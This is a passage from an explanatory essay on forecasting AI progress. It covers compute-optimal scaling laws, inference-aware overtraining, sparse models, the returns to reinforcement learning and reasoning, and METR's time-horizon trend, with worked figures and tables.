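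Hypermind's interface limited how wide a forecast could be, which may have made the misses look worse. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a wider limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range. But Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety for a forecast without such a limit, and 50.3% on MATH was around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

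Hypermind's forecasters missed again the next year. In July 2022, their median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva would already give 74.2%. Steinhardt's median forecast was 82%. *Language models surprised us* reports that the result was 86.4%, achieved by GPT-4. The forecasters had known about Chinchilla for months when they made this forecast, so a surprise change in the scaling prescription can't explain the second miss.

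### Means and results

Developers choose the number of parameters and tokens to get a capable model at an acceptable cost, and they change these numbers when they find a better way to do that. The numbers are therefore a poor stand-in for the result developers want, even if the two have moved together closely in the past.

Forecasters kept making this substitution after the Chinchilla paper came out. In July 2022, Villalobos and colleagues described trends in parameter counts as relevant to "forecasting model size and thus AI capabilities". Steinhardt made a subtler version of the mistake that month. He took Chinchilla into account when he forecast the next MATH score, but estimated the gain from larger models as if their training data would stay the same. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he called this an oversight and estimated that it added about two points to his forecast's error.

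Test scores have since become only weakly related to model size. According to the AI Index, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU in 2024 had 3.8 billion parameters. That is an 18-fold drop from Chinchilla, which scored 67.6% in 2022 with 70 billion. The AI Index reports a 142-fold drop because it wrongly lists a 540-billion-parameter model as the smallest above 60% in 2022.

Forecasts of total training compute held up much better than forecasts of parameter counts. Nardo assumed compute would keep growing 6.8-fold a year, its rate from 2018 to 2022. The AI Index's doubling time of five months is equivalent to 5.3-fold growth a year, and Epoch estimates four- to fivefold. By those estimates, Nardo's rate gives a total about three to eight times too high after four years. Nardo also assumed parameters would grow threefold a year, which over the same period gives a total almost 70 times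 too high by Omdia's figure of 5% a year.

Developers also choose how much compute to use, but under every prescription more compute gives a better model. The prescriptions differ in how they divide compute between model size (N) and data (D), so a new one can change N and D by large factors while compute (C) stays on trend. This makes compute safer to extrapolate than N or D. However, better methods keep changing how much capability each FLOP yields, so a forecast of capability needs a more direct measure of results.

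Some questions are directly about N or D, such as how much memory future models will need or how much text developers will try to license. For these, a forecaster can project compute first and then work out N and D under several prescriptions. In the table based on Nardo's equations, roughly the same compute gives 42 trillion parameters under Kaplan's prescription and 0.7 trillion under Hoffmann's. A forecast of model size made in 2021 would have needed a range about that wide to reflect the uncertainty.

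## Adding the cost of running the model

Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed about how to split training compute between model size and data, but both left out the cost of running the model after training. A company with millions of users pays for every token its model processes. When that cost is included, the cheapest way to reach a given quality is to train a smaller model on more text.

### Training and serving in one budget

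Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, a third of the cost of training. Sardana and colleagues therefore look for the model size N and training tokens D that minimise

6ND + 2NT

where T is the number of tokens the model reads and writes for users over its lifetime. Hoffmann's team fixed the compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana's team fix the loss and look for the lowest compute. With Hoffmann's formula, the minimum is where

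αA/N^α = (βB/D^β)(1 + T/3D)

If T is zero, this is the condition for the compute-optimal split. If T is three times D, serving takes as much compute as training, and the right-hand side doubles. The model should then be smaller, which raises the size penalty, and trained on more data, which lowers the data penalty to compensate. No general formula gives N and D from this equation, so the team solved it numerically.

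A model with 13 billion parameters and 577 billion training tokens is compute-optimal by the constants the team used. Training it takes 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, and serving 2 trillion tokens takes another 5.2 × 10²². A model with 7 billion parameters can reach the same loss if it trains on about 1.24 trillion tokens. This raises training compute to 5.2 × 10²² FLOP but lowers serving compute to 2.8 × 10²², so the total falls from 9.7 to 8.0 × 10²², a saving of 17%. The savings from serving the smaller model offset its extra training compute after about 590 billion served tokens.

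In the team's second example, replacing a 30-billion-parameter model that serves 10 trillion tokens with a 13.6-billion one trained on 2.84 times the data saves 28%. The advice hardly changes when demand is low. For a model that will serve 100 billion tokens, the best way to match the quality of a compute-optimal 7-billion model is to train a 6-billion one on 1.18 times the data.

These examples use Hoffmann's constants, which Epoch AI later corrected. The table repeats both calculations with Epoch's refit.

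| Constants | Tokens served | Compute-optimal model | Cheapest model with the same loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 2 trillion | 13 billion parameters, 577 billion tokens | 7 billion parameters, 1.24 trillion tokens | 17% |
| Epoch's refit | 2 trillion | 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 6.1 billion parameters, 740 billion tokens | 29% |
| Hoffmann | 10 trillion | 30 billion parameters, 1.56 trillion tokens | 13.6 billion parameters, 4.4 trillion tokens | 28% |
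| Epoch's refit | 10 trillion | 30 billion parameters, 580 billion tokens | 11.6 billion parameters, 2.5 trillion tokens | 43% |

The refit gives larger savings because its compute-optimal models are trained on less text than Hoffmann's models of the same size. They are somewhat worse but cheaper to train, so serving makes up more of the total cost.

Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, object that the method is impractical because a developer would have to know the lifetime demand for a model before training it. The formula does need that figure, but a rough guess will often do. If a developer trains the 7-billion model expecting demand of 2 trillion tokens and only 500 billion arrive, the total cost is 2% higher than with the 13-billion model. If 20 trillion arrive, it is 41% lower. Guessing too high adds much less to the total cost than guessing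 too low, so a developer who is unsure should lean towards the smaller model.

### FLOPs and dollars

Counting FLOPs understates how much serving costs. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory, which leaves most of their arithmetic units idle. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips run at 50% of their peak speed in training and 1% when generating text. At the hardware prices they use, a generated token costs roughly six times as much as a training token, although it takes a third of the FLOPs.

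This changes the prescription a great deal. Suppose a model must match the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and serve 5 trillion tokens. Minimising FLOPs leads to a model with 16.4 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which uses 16% fewer FLOPs. Minimising dollars leads to one with 8.6 billion parameters trained on 12.1 trillion tokens, about 1,400 per parameter, which reduces the cost from $10.8 million to $4.5 million.

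The 1% figure is probably too pessimistic for a busy service in 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyses Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, running on racks of 72 Nvidia chips. The chips can fetch the parameters once and use them for many users at the same time. In Epoch's idealised calculation, arithmetic replaces memory as the bottleneck at about 870 simultaneous users per rack when requests have 8,000 input tokens, and at about 130 when they have 25,000. The cost of serving a token therefore depends on how busy the service is and how long the requests are.

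The cost of running a model also depends on its shape. Bian and colleagues measured up to a 3.5-fold difference in response time between models of the same size, mainly because a computer has to work through a model's layers one after another. On their test machine, one model with about a billion parameters was slower than another with 14 billion. They propose setting limits on size, training data and response time, then looking for the lowest loss within those limits. This suits a developer who is building for a particular phone or making a chatbot that has to respond quickly, but it is less useful to an outside forecaster, who rarely knows the limits.

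### Do small models keep learning?

All of this assumes that a small model keeps improving long after the compute-optimal point. Before Sardana's experiments, the researcher Harm de Vries had suggested that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size could never catch up, however much text it was trained on. Sardana and colleagues tested this by training 47 models, from 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling with no sign of levelling off, and average scores on a broad set of tests improved with it. But the evidence above 1,000 tokens per parameter comes only from the 150-million-parameter model.

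The models kept learning, but more slowly than the usual formula predicts. The team fitted Hoffmann's formula four times, first to the runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter and then to larger and larger sets, ending with all the runs. For a model of 367 million parameters, the first and last fits both give a loss of 3.01 at 20 tokens per parameter. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, the first fit gives 2.47 and the last gives 2.65, so the first overstates the benefit of the extra text by about half.

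The same bias affects the team's own recommendations, because they calculated the savings with constants from Hoffmann's runs, nearly all of which had fewer than 100 tokens per parameter. The replacement models in the examples have about 180 and 330, so they would probably need more text than calculated, which would reduce the savings. The *Skaling* formula, in which extra tokens help small models less than large ones, also implies this. Epoch's correction raises the estimated savings and correcting for this bias would probably lower them, so the direction of the advice is much more certain than the percentages.

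A more encouraging result comes from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models, from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three datasets with 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. If α and β are equal, Hoffmann's formula can be rewritten in terms of training compute C and the ratio M = D/N:

L = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η))C^(−η)

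At a fixed ratio, the loss above the floor E falls as a power of compute. A higher ratio raises the whole curve but leaves the exponent η unchanged. A developer who overtrains at every scale therefore needs more compute by a constant factor to reach the same loss, but keeps the same rate of improvement.

Gadre's fit predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, using small runs that together took 1/300 of the compute. This result seems to contradict Sardana's finding because the two teams fitted different data. Gadre's fit included a model trained on 320 tokens per parameter, half the ratio of the model being predicted, whereas Sardana's biased fit included none above 100. A law fitted partly to overtrained models is a better choice for predicting other overtrained models.

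Test scores were harder to predict than loss. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error over 17 tasks to within 3.6% for the overtrained model. For single tasks, their predictions for the 6.9-billion-parameter model were often off by more than 10%. On one common-sense test, they were off by about 80% with two of the three training datasets. They had picked the 17 tasks from a set of 46 because small models already did better than chance on them.

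### When the model gets several attempts

Sardana's calculation treats serving only as a cost. But a developer can also spend compute at the time of use to get better answers, for example by letting the model try a problem several times. A small model can make more attempts than a large one for the same money. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas, called Train-to-Test laws, for choosing the model size N, the number of training tokens D and the number of attempts k together.

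Their measure of success is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 10%, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 65%. The average over a set of problems is lower because problems differ in difficulty. If the model solves half of them 20% of the time and the other half never, its average success rate on one attempt is still 10%, but with ten attempts it solves only 45% of the problems on average. Roberts and colleagues allow for this by fitting a spread of difficulties as well as an average.

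There are two separate limits, 6ND for training and 2Nk for use. (The second is the cost per token of making k attempts.) With the limit on use fixed, halving the model's size doubles the number of attempts. In the simpler of the team's two versions, the loss has an extra term, H/k^θ, for the limited number of attempts. The best size is then where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β + θH/k^θ

The last term further penalizes size because a larger model gets fewer attempts, and it moves the optimum to smaller models even before accounting for the number of users. Because the two limits are separate, a developer can't use the laws to decide how to divide spending between training and use.

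The team fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Porian's earlier experiments supplied 85 of the models, and the team trained the other 21 far past the compute-optimal point. When fitted only to the 85, the two versions predicted the new models' performance with average errors of 2.8% and 8.4%, and both were somewhat too optimistic. Extrapolated to larger budgets, both versions recommend far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

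With budgets of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training and 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token for use, the best overtrained model scored 49.9% on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, while the best compute-optimal model scored 27.3%. The overtrained model had 37 million parameters, was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, and could make 27 attempts within the budget for use. The compute-optimal model had 455 million parameters, was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter, and could make two attempts. The overtrained models did better on all eight tasks. They also did better on the three tasks where the team fine-tuned the models, though fine-tuning made the recommended ratios less extreme.

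There are good reasons not to apply these ratios to frontier models. The largest model had fewer than a billion parameters, and the team's forecasts extend to 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 100,000 times the compute of the largest training run. The models also failed most of the tasks, even though the tasks were simple. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the overtrained model scored 0.14% and the other model scored 0.07%.

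The bigger problem is that pass@k counts a success if any attempt is correct, even if the user can't tell which one. That is reasonable for code with good tests or for a proof that a computer can check. For a medical question or a business plan, someone has to choose among the answers. A user who picked one of the 27 at random would do no better than with a single attempt by a 37-million-parameter model. Choosing the most common answer recovers some of the benefit, but only on questions where that answer is right. The case for extreme overtraining is therefore strongest where answers are easy to check. The laws also cover only independent attempts, not models trained to reason at length.

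### What developers have been doing

Developers have moved far in the direction these calculations support. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in models with downloadable weights grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to August 2025, and recent models had about 400 tokens per parameter, about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. In the table, figures for the first six models come from an Epoch AI dataset, and the last two rows are calculated from the developers' own figures.

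| Model | Year | Type | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | Dense | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | Dense | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | Dense | 39 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2024 | Dense | 554 | 554 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | Mixture of experts | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | Mixture of experts | 16 | 484 |
| Marin | 2026 | Mixture of experts | 34 | 780 |
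| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | Mixture of experts | 21 | 670 |

The ratio of tokens to parameters varies a lot within one company's range of models. Meta trained all its Llama 3 models, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, so their ratios run from about 1,900 for the smallest to 39 for the largest, which is within a factor of two of the Chinchilla rule. Meta seems to have gathered one body of text and used it for every size. If so, the smallest model's ratio is a by-product of that choice and poor evidence of what Meta thought was optimal.

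If the growth Epoch found had continued, a typical open model of mid-2026 would be trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter. Marin and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are below that. Two models are too few to show that the trend has slowed, but it would be surprising if it hadn't, because tripling the ratio every year requires three times as much text or a third as many active parameters each time.

(Published ratios need checking. Roberts and colleagues write that Llama 2 7B had about 290 times the recommended ratio. It had about 290 tokens per parameter, which is 14 times the recommendation.)

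### Sparse models

The last four rows again show how much a sparse model's ratio depends on whether one counts active or total parameters. Both counts affect cost, because the active parameters determine the FLOPs per token and the total determines how much memory the model takes up.

A FLOP budget alone doesn't determine how sparse a model should be. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) at Amazon fitted a scaling law to sparse models with up to 79 billion parameters. At every compute budget, predicted loss fell as models became sparser, up to the sparsest they considered, in which 98.5% of the parameters are inactive for any given token. The best design had more total parameters and fewer active ones than less sparse designs. They found an optimum below that maximum sparsity only when they accounted for the hardware. With four servers and five days, models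 with more than 96% of their parameters inactive ran too inefficiently to finish the planned training. The prescription therefore depends on the hardware, and two developers with the same FLOP budget can have good reasons to build different models.

*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), a Tencent study based on 446 experiments, likewise found that the best share of active parameters falls as total model size grows. If so, total parameters will keep growing faster than active ones, and anyone forecasting "model size" has to specify which count they mean.

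Total parameters may still matter for what a model learns. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained families of sparse models on 125 billion tokens. Adding experts always lowered the training loss, and scores on tests of memorised facts rose as the loss fell. But scores on school mathematics problems rose and then fell, peaking at around 20 tokens per total parameter. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra test-time compute removed this pattern. The large sparse models in the table are close to this ratio, but the experiments were too small to show that 20 is the right number for them.

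The same experiments weaken the assumption in Sardana's method that models with equal loss are equally good. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more active compute per token did better at reasoning. In Sardana's dense models, loss was closely linked to average test scores, so the assumption is reasonable for broad averages of easy tasks. But a small model that matches a larger one's loss may still be worse at reasoning, and some of the calculated saving would then come from accepting lower quality.

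*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that sparse models overfit more to repeated data than dense models do, which also makes it harder to raise the ratio by reusing text.

### What changes for the forecaster

Any forecast of model size then has to account for expected demand. Epoch AI's 2026 estimates give a sense of how large that demand can be. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its services, or about 38 quadrillion a year. A model that handled 1% of that for a year would process about 380 trillion tokens. If it had been trained on 33 trillion tokens, like DeepSeek-V4, serving it for that year would take almost four times as many FLOPs as training it.

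Demand is also growing faster than training sets. Epoch estimates that the number of tokens processed grows about tenfold a year, while training sets grow about 2.8-fold if they double every eight months. The ratio of served to training tokens would then rise about 3.5-fold a year, which would keep pushing developers towards smaller models. But Epoch also estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows only 3.4-fold a year. If capacity sets the limit, the ratio would rise only about 1.2-fold a year, unless developers reduce the compute their models need per token. Either way, developers have a reason to use fewer active parameters, but forecasters can't yet say how strong that reason will be.

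Model size is no longer a useful sign of capability. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year. The largest training runs also stopped growing for a while. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch's estimate that GPT-5 took less compute to pretrain than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Part of the reason was that OpenAI needed its chips for other work. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, estimated that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which the earlier trend implied, would have tied up around half of them for three months. Companies need the same chips to train models and to serve users, so a forecaster can't assume that a company's largest training run will grow as fast as its stock of chips.

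Training compute is a better guide to a model's capability than size, but an overtrained model is less capable than its training compute suggests. Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. By Epoch's refit, a compute-optimal model with 34 billion parameters and about 640 billion tokens would reach the same loss with 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 5.5 times less. With Hoffmann's published constants, the factor is 2.5. Both factors are probably too low, because both formulas overestimate the benefit of extra text at 1,900 tokens per parameter. Anyone who fits a trend of capability against training compute, or writes a rule based on it, should first convert each model to its compute-optimal equivalent. Otherwise a shift towards overtraining will look like a slowdown in AI progress.

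Still, Meta's choice was not wasteful. By the same refit, the compute saved by running the 8-billion-parameter model offsets its extra training after it has served about 11 trillion tokens. Google's services process that many in under three hours.

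## Adding reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, combined longer reasoning before each answer with training by *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model learns to solve problems by trial and error. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that until then, most language models got about 100 times more compute in *pretraining*, where a model learns to predict text, than in *post-training*, which covers all later training. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's prescriptions apply only to pretraining, so developers can't use either to decide how much compute to move to post-training.

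### Learning from checked answers

The RL behind reasoning models needs problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math problems with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, often 16, and a program scores each one. Training then makes the above-average solutions more likely and the below-average ones less likely. If 4 of the 16 are right and a right answer scores 1, the average is 0.25, so each right solution gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

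Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than pretraining because the model has to generate each solution before training on it. Generation adds about a third to the 6ND estimate of training FLOPs.

Each solution includes a *chain of thought*, the working that comes before the final answer. Training makes working that leads to right answers more common and enables models to make good use of much longer chains. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and the reasoning model that probably came from it, Sonnet 3.7. When their answers were the same length, the reasoning model did only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from chains about 30 times longer, which cost about 30 times more every time someone uses the model. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord argues that this pattern is general.

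Researchers still disagree about whether RL teaches a model new ways to reason or makes it choose better among those it already has. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with RL on mathematics problems and found that the average number of distinct strategies in its solutions to each problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Across their tests, RL most often raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts, which weakens the case for repeated sampling with such models. On a planning task where the original model rarely succeeded, however, the single-attempt rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and the chance of at least one success rose from 34% to 51%. In their mathematical model, RL could produce either result just by changing how often the model uses each of its existing strategies.

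### How the returns scale

The closest thing to a Chinchilla paper for RL is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), most of whom did the work at Meta. They fitted the share of problems solved, R, to the compute spent on RL, C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. With a B of about 2, close to the value for their best method, a third of C_mid brings 10% of the gain, three times C_mid brings 90% and ten times brings 99%. A ninefold increase in compute, from a third of C_mid to three times C_mid, can therefore bring 80% of the possible gain from RL, while a further tenfold increase brings only about 10%.

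The team fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. This was a twofold extrapolation, on problems like those in the training set. Hoffmann's second method, by comparison, extrapolated 190-fold to Gopher's budget.

The ceiling also depends on the method. In one experiment, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer chains of thought and larger batches also raised it, but both slowed early progress. A developer who compared methods only in short runs could therefore pick the wrong one. Model size still mattered, as a larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

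A forecaster can't tell from early data how close the ceiling is. Cheng and colleagues fitted both an S-curve like Khatri's and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and the two were often nearly indistinguishable over the range of the fit. When the team extended training to almost twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

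### Ord's price for reinforcement learning

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates the returns to RL and test-time compute at the frontier from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, over a hundredfold range of compute. A hundred times more test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, whereas a hundred times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. OpenAI's chart for o3, the next model, has about the same slope. After roughly ten times as much RL, o3 matched o1's results with about a third as many tokens, so tenfold more RL improved results about as much as threefold more reasoning.

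Scaling up RL added little to total training compute at first because RL was such a small part of it. Suppose RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute. The first tenfold increase raises total training compute by 9%, and the second, which brings RL level with pretraining, raises it by 82%. The third multiplies the total by 5.5. Epoch reports an estimate that developers could scale RL tenfold every four months, and at that pace RL would match pretraining in only eight months. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the model's RL compute had already caught up with its pretraining compute.

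Ord concluded that cheap RL scaling was nearly over and that further gains would have to come mostly from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost each time a model is used. He also estimated that RL would have to grow a millionfold to match one of the jumps between earlier GPT generations, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining. This estimate is much less reliable than his first conclusion because it multiplies several conversion rates taken from different models and tests.

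Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes the numbers. OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the best-known version of the o1 charts, and there are few data points. Better methods also improve performance faster as compute increases. The method of Khatri and colleagues improved more than twice as fast with compute as an older standard one, although in much smaller runs. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability also falls by very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, one OpenAI model used 43 million tokens to score about 27% in April 2025. Eight months later, another needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost.

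Ord's ratio describes OpenAI's models from o1 to GPT-5 reasonably well, but it is a poor constant to build into a forecast for 2027. RL's share of the training budget is a more reliable guide. However steep the slope, scaling RL adds little to the total budget while that share is small, but much more once it reaches half.

### Where the compute went

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5, and used less training compute. Epoch's explanation is that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and keep the same performance. In its illustration, pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million. The total falls about ninefold, compared with a gain of 1.7 to 4 times for Chinchilla at PaLM's scale. The ninefold figure is rough, depends on the test, and applies to tasks where reasoning helps.

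OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch argues that OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the training tasks to do so, while Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. On this account, GPT-5 was small because the new prescription was immature, and Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, GPT-4o. Outsiders generally guess something similar, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. If they are right, OpenAI made more than a year of progress with almost no new pretraining.

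The split was less extreme elsewhere. Khatri and colleagues put RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an open reasoning model from January 2025, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. No leading developer publishes a full breakdown. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5's smaller training run doesn't mean that OpenAI was cutting back.

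Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### The stall that didn't come

In late 2024, news reports that larger pretraining runs were bringing disappointing gains led some commentators to predict that AI progress would stall. GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm this prediction when it was released in February 2025. Josh You of Epoch told the publication Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

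The prediction was partly right about pretraining. As far as the AI Futures Project could tell in early 2026, no leading company had done a substantially larger training run in the year after GPT-4.5. But this doesn't show that pretraining had stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, released within eight months of each other, to estimate how test scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5's scores were at or above what that trend predicts for ten times GPT-4's compute. Developers turned away from larger pretraining runs because they found cheaper ways to get the same improvement.

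Forecasters who predicted a stall had equated one input with progress, but those who expected RL to produce a leap also did badly. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, recalls that he had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. By August, progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. Forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%.

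### METR's time horizon

The best-known evidence on whether reasoning models changed the pace of progress is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it to express AI capability in human terms. They timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks, ranging from a few seconds of work to many hours, and took the average time of those who succeeded. Then they had AI models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results:

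P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty in human hours, not how long an AI can work on its own. A model may finish a task in minutes that takes a person eight hours.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 1 hour 3 minutes. This implies that b is about 0.5, so the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Users who need reliable work should therefore expect a much shorter horizon than the 50% figure.

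METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table shows how the pace depends on the starting point, using METR's estimates for GPT-2 (2 seconds), GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus (4 minutes each) and Claude Opus 4.6.

| From | To | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 120-fold | 7.1 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 218-fold | 4.5 months |
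| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 218-fold | 3.0 months |

Someone who started from GPT-4 and assumed a doubling every seven months would have predicted a time horizon of about two hours for February 2026, which was too low by a factor of seven. Most of that error came after the arrival of reasoning models. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forecaster's post from early 2026, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since.

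### Did the trend bend?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checking which best predicted the following six months. For the time horizon, a mathematics index and Epoch's combined capability index, the best predictions came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models (on a logarithmic scale for the horizon). The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

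Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, but they extrapolate very differently. A steeper straight line gives steady exponential growth in the time horizon, while one of the other candidates reaches infinity on a finite date. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* finds an infinite horizon plausible, since the horizon can grow without limit if success falls less and less with task length. But the commenter warns that estimates of how steeply success falls are too noisy to extrapolate on their own.

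Epoch's result also can't show which part of the new prescription was responsible, because RL, longer reasoning and greater test-time compute all arrived within a few months. Epoch found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Recent RL has not focused on that setting, so the acceleration may be confined to the kinds of task developers train on. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

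The human times are another source of doubt. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, but it measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. With the new tasks, the doubling time over the whole period since 2019 was still 196 days, but the points fitted a straight line slightly less well, as one would expect if the trend had bent.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon but does not change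 the growth rate. However, the analysis does not rule out that METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would distort the growth rate too.

A more awkward problem is that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had horizons of about 4 minutes in early 2024, so this probably accounts for some of the rapid growth that followed. It can't explain all of it, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of about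 50 minutes in February 2025, and the best horizon grew about 17-fold over the next year.

So the trend did change, at least for software tasks with checkable results. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

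### How the AI Futures Project updated

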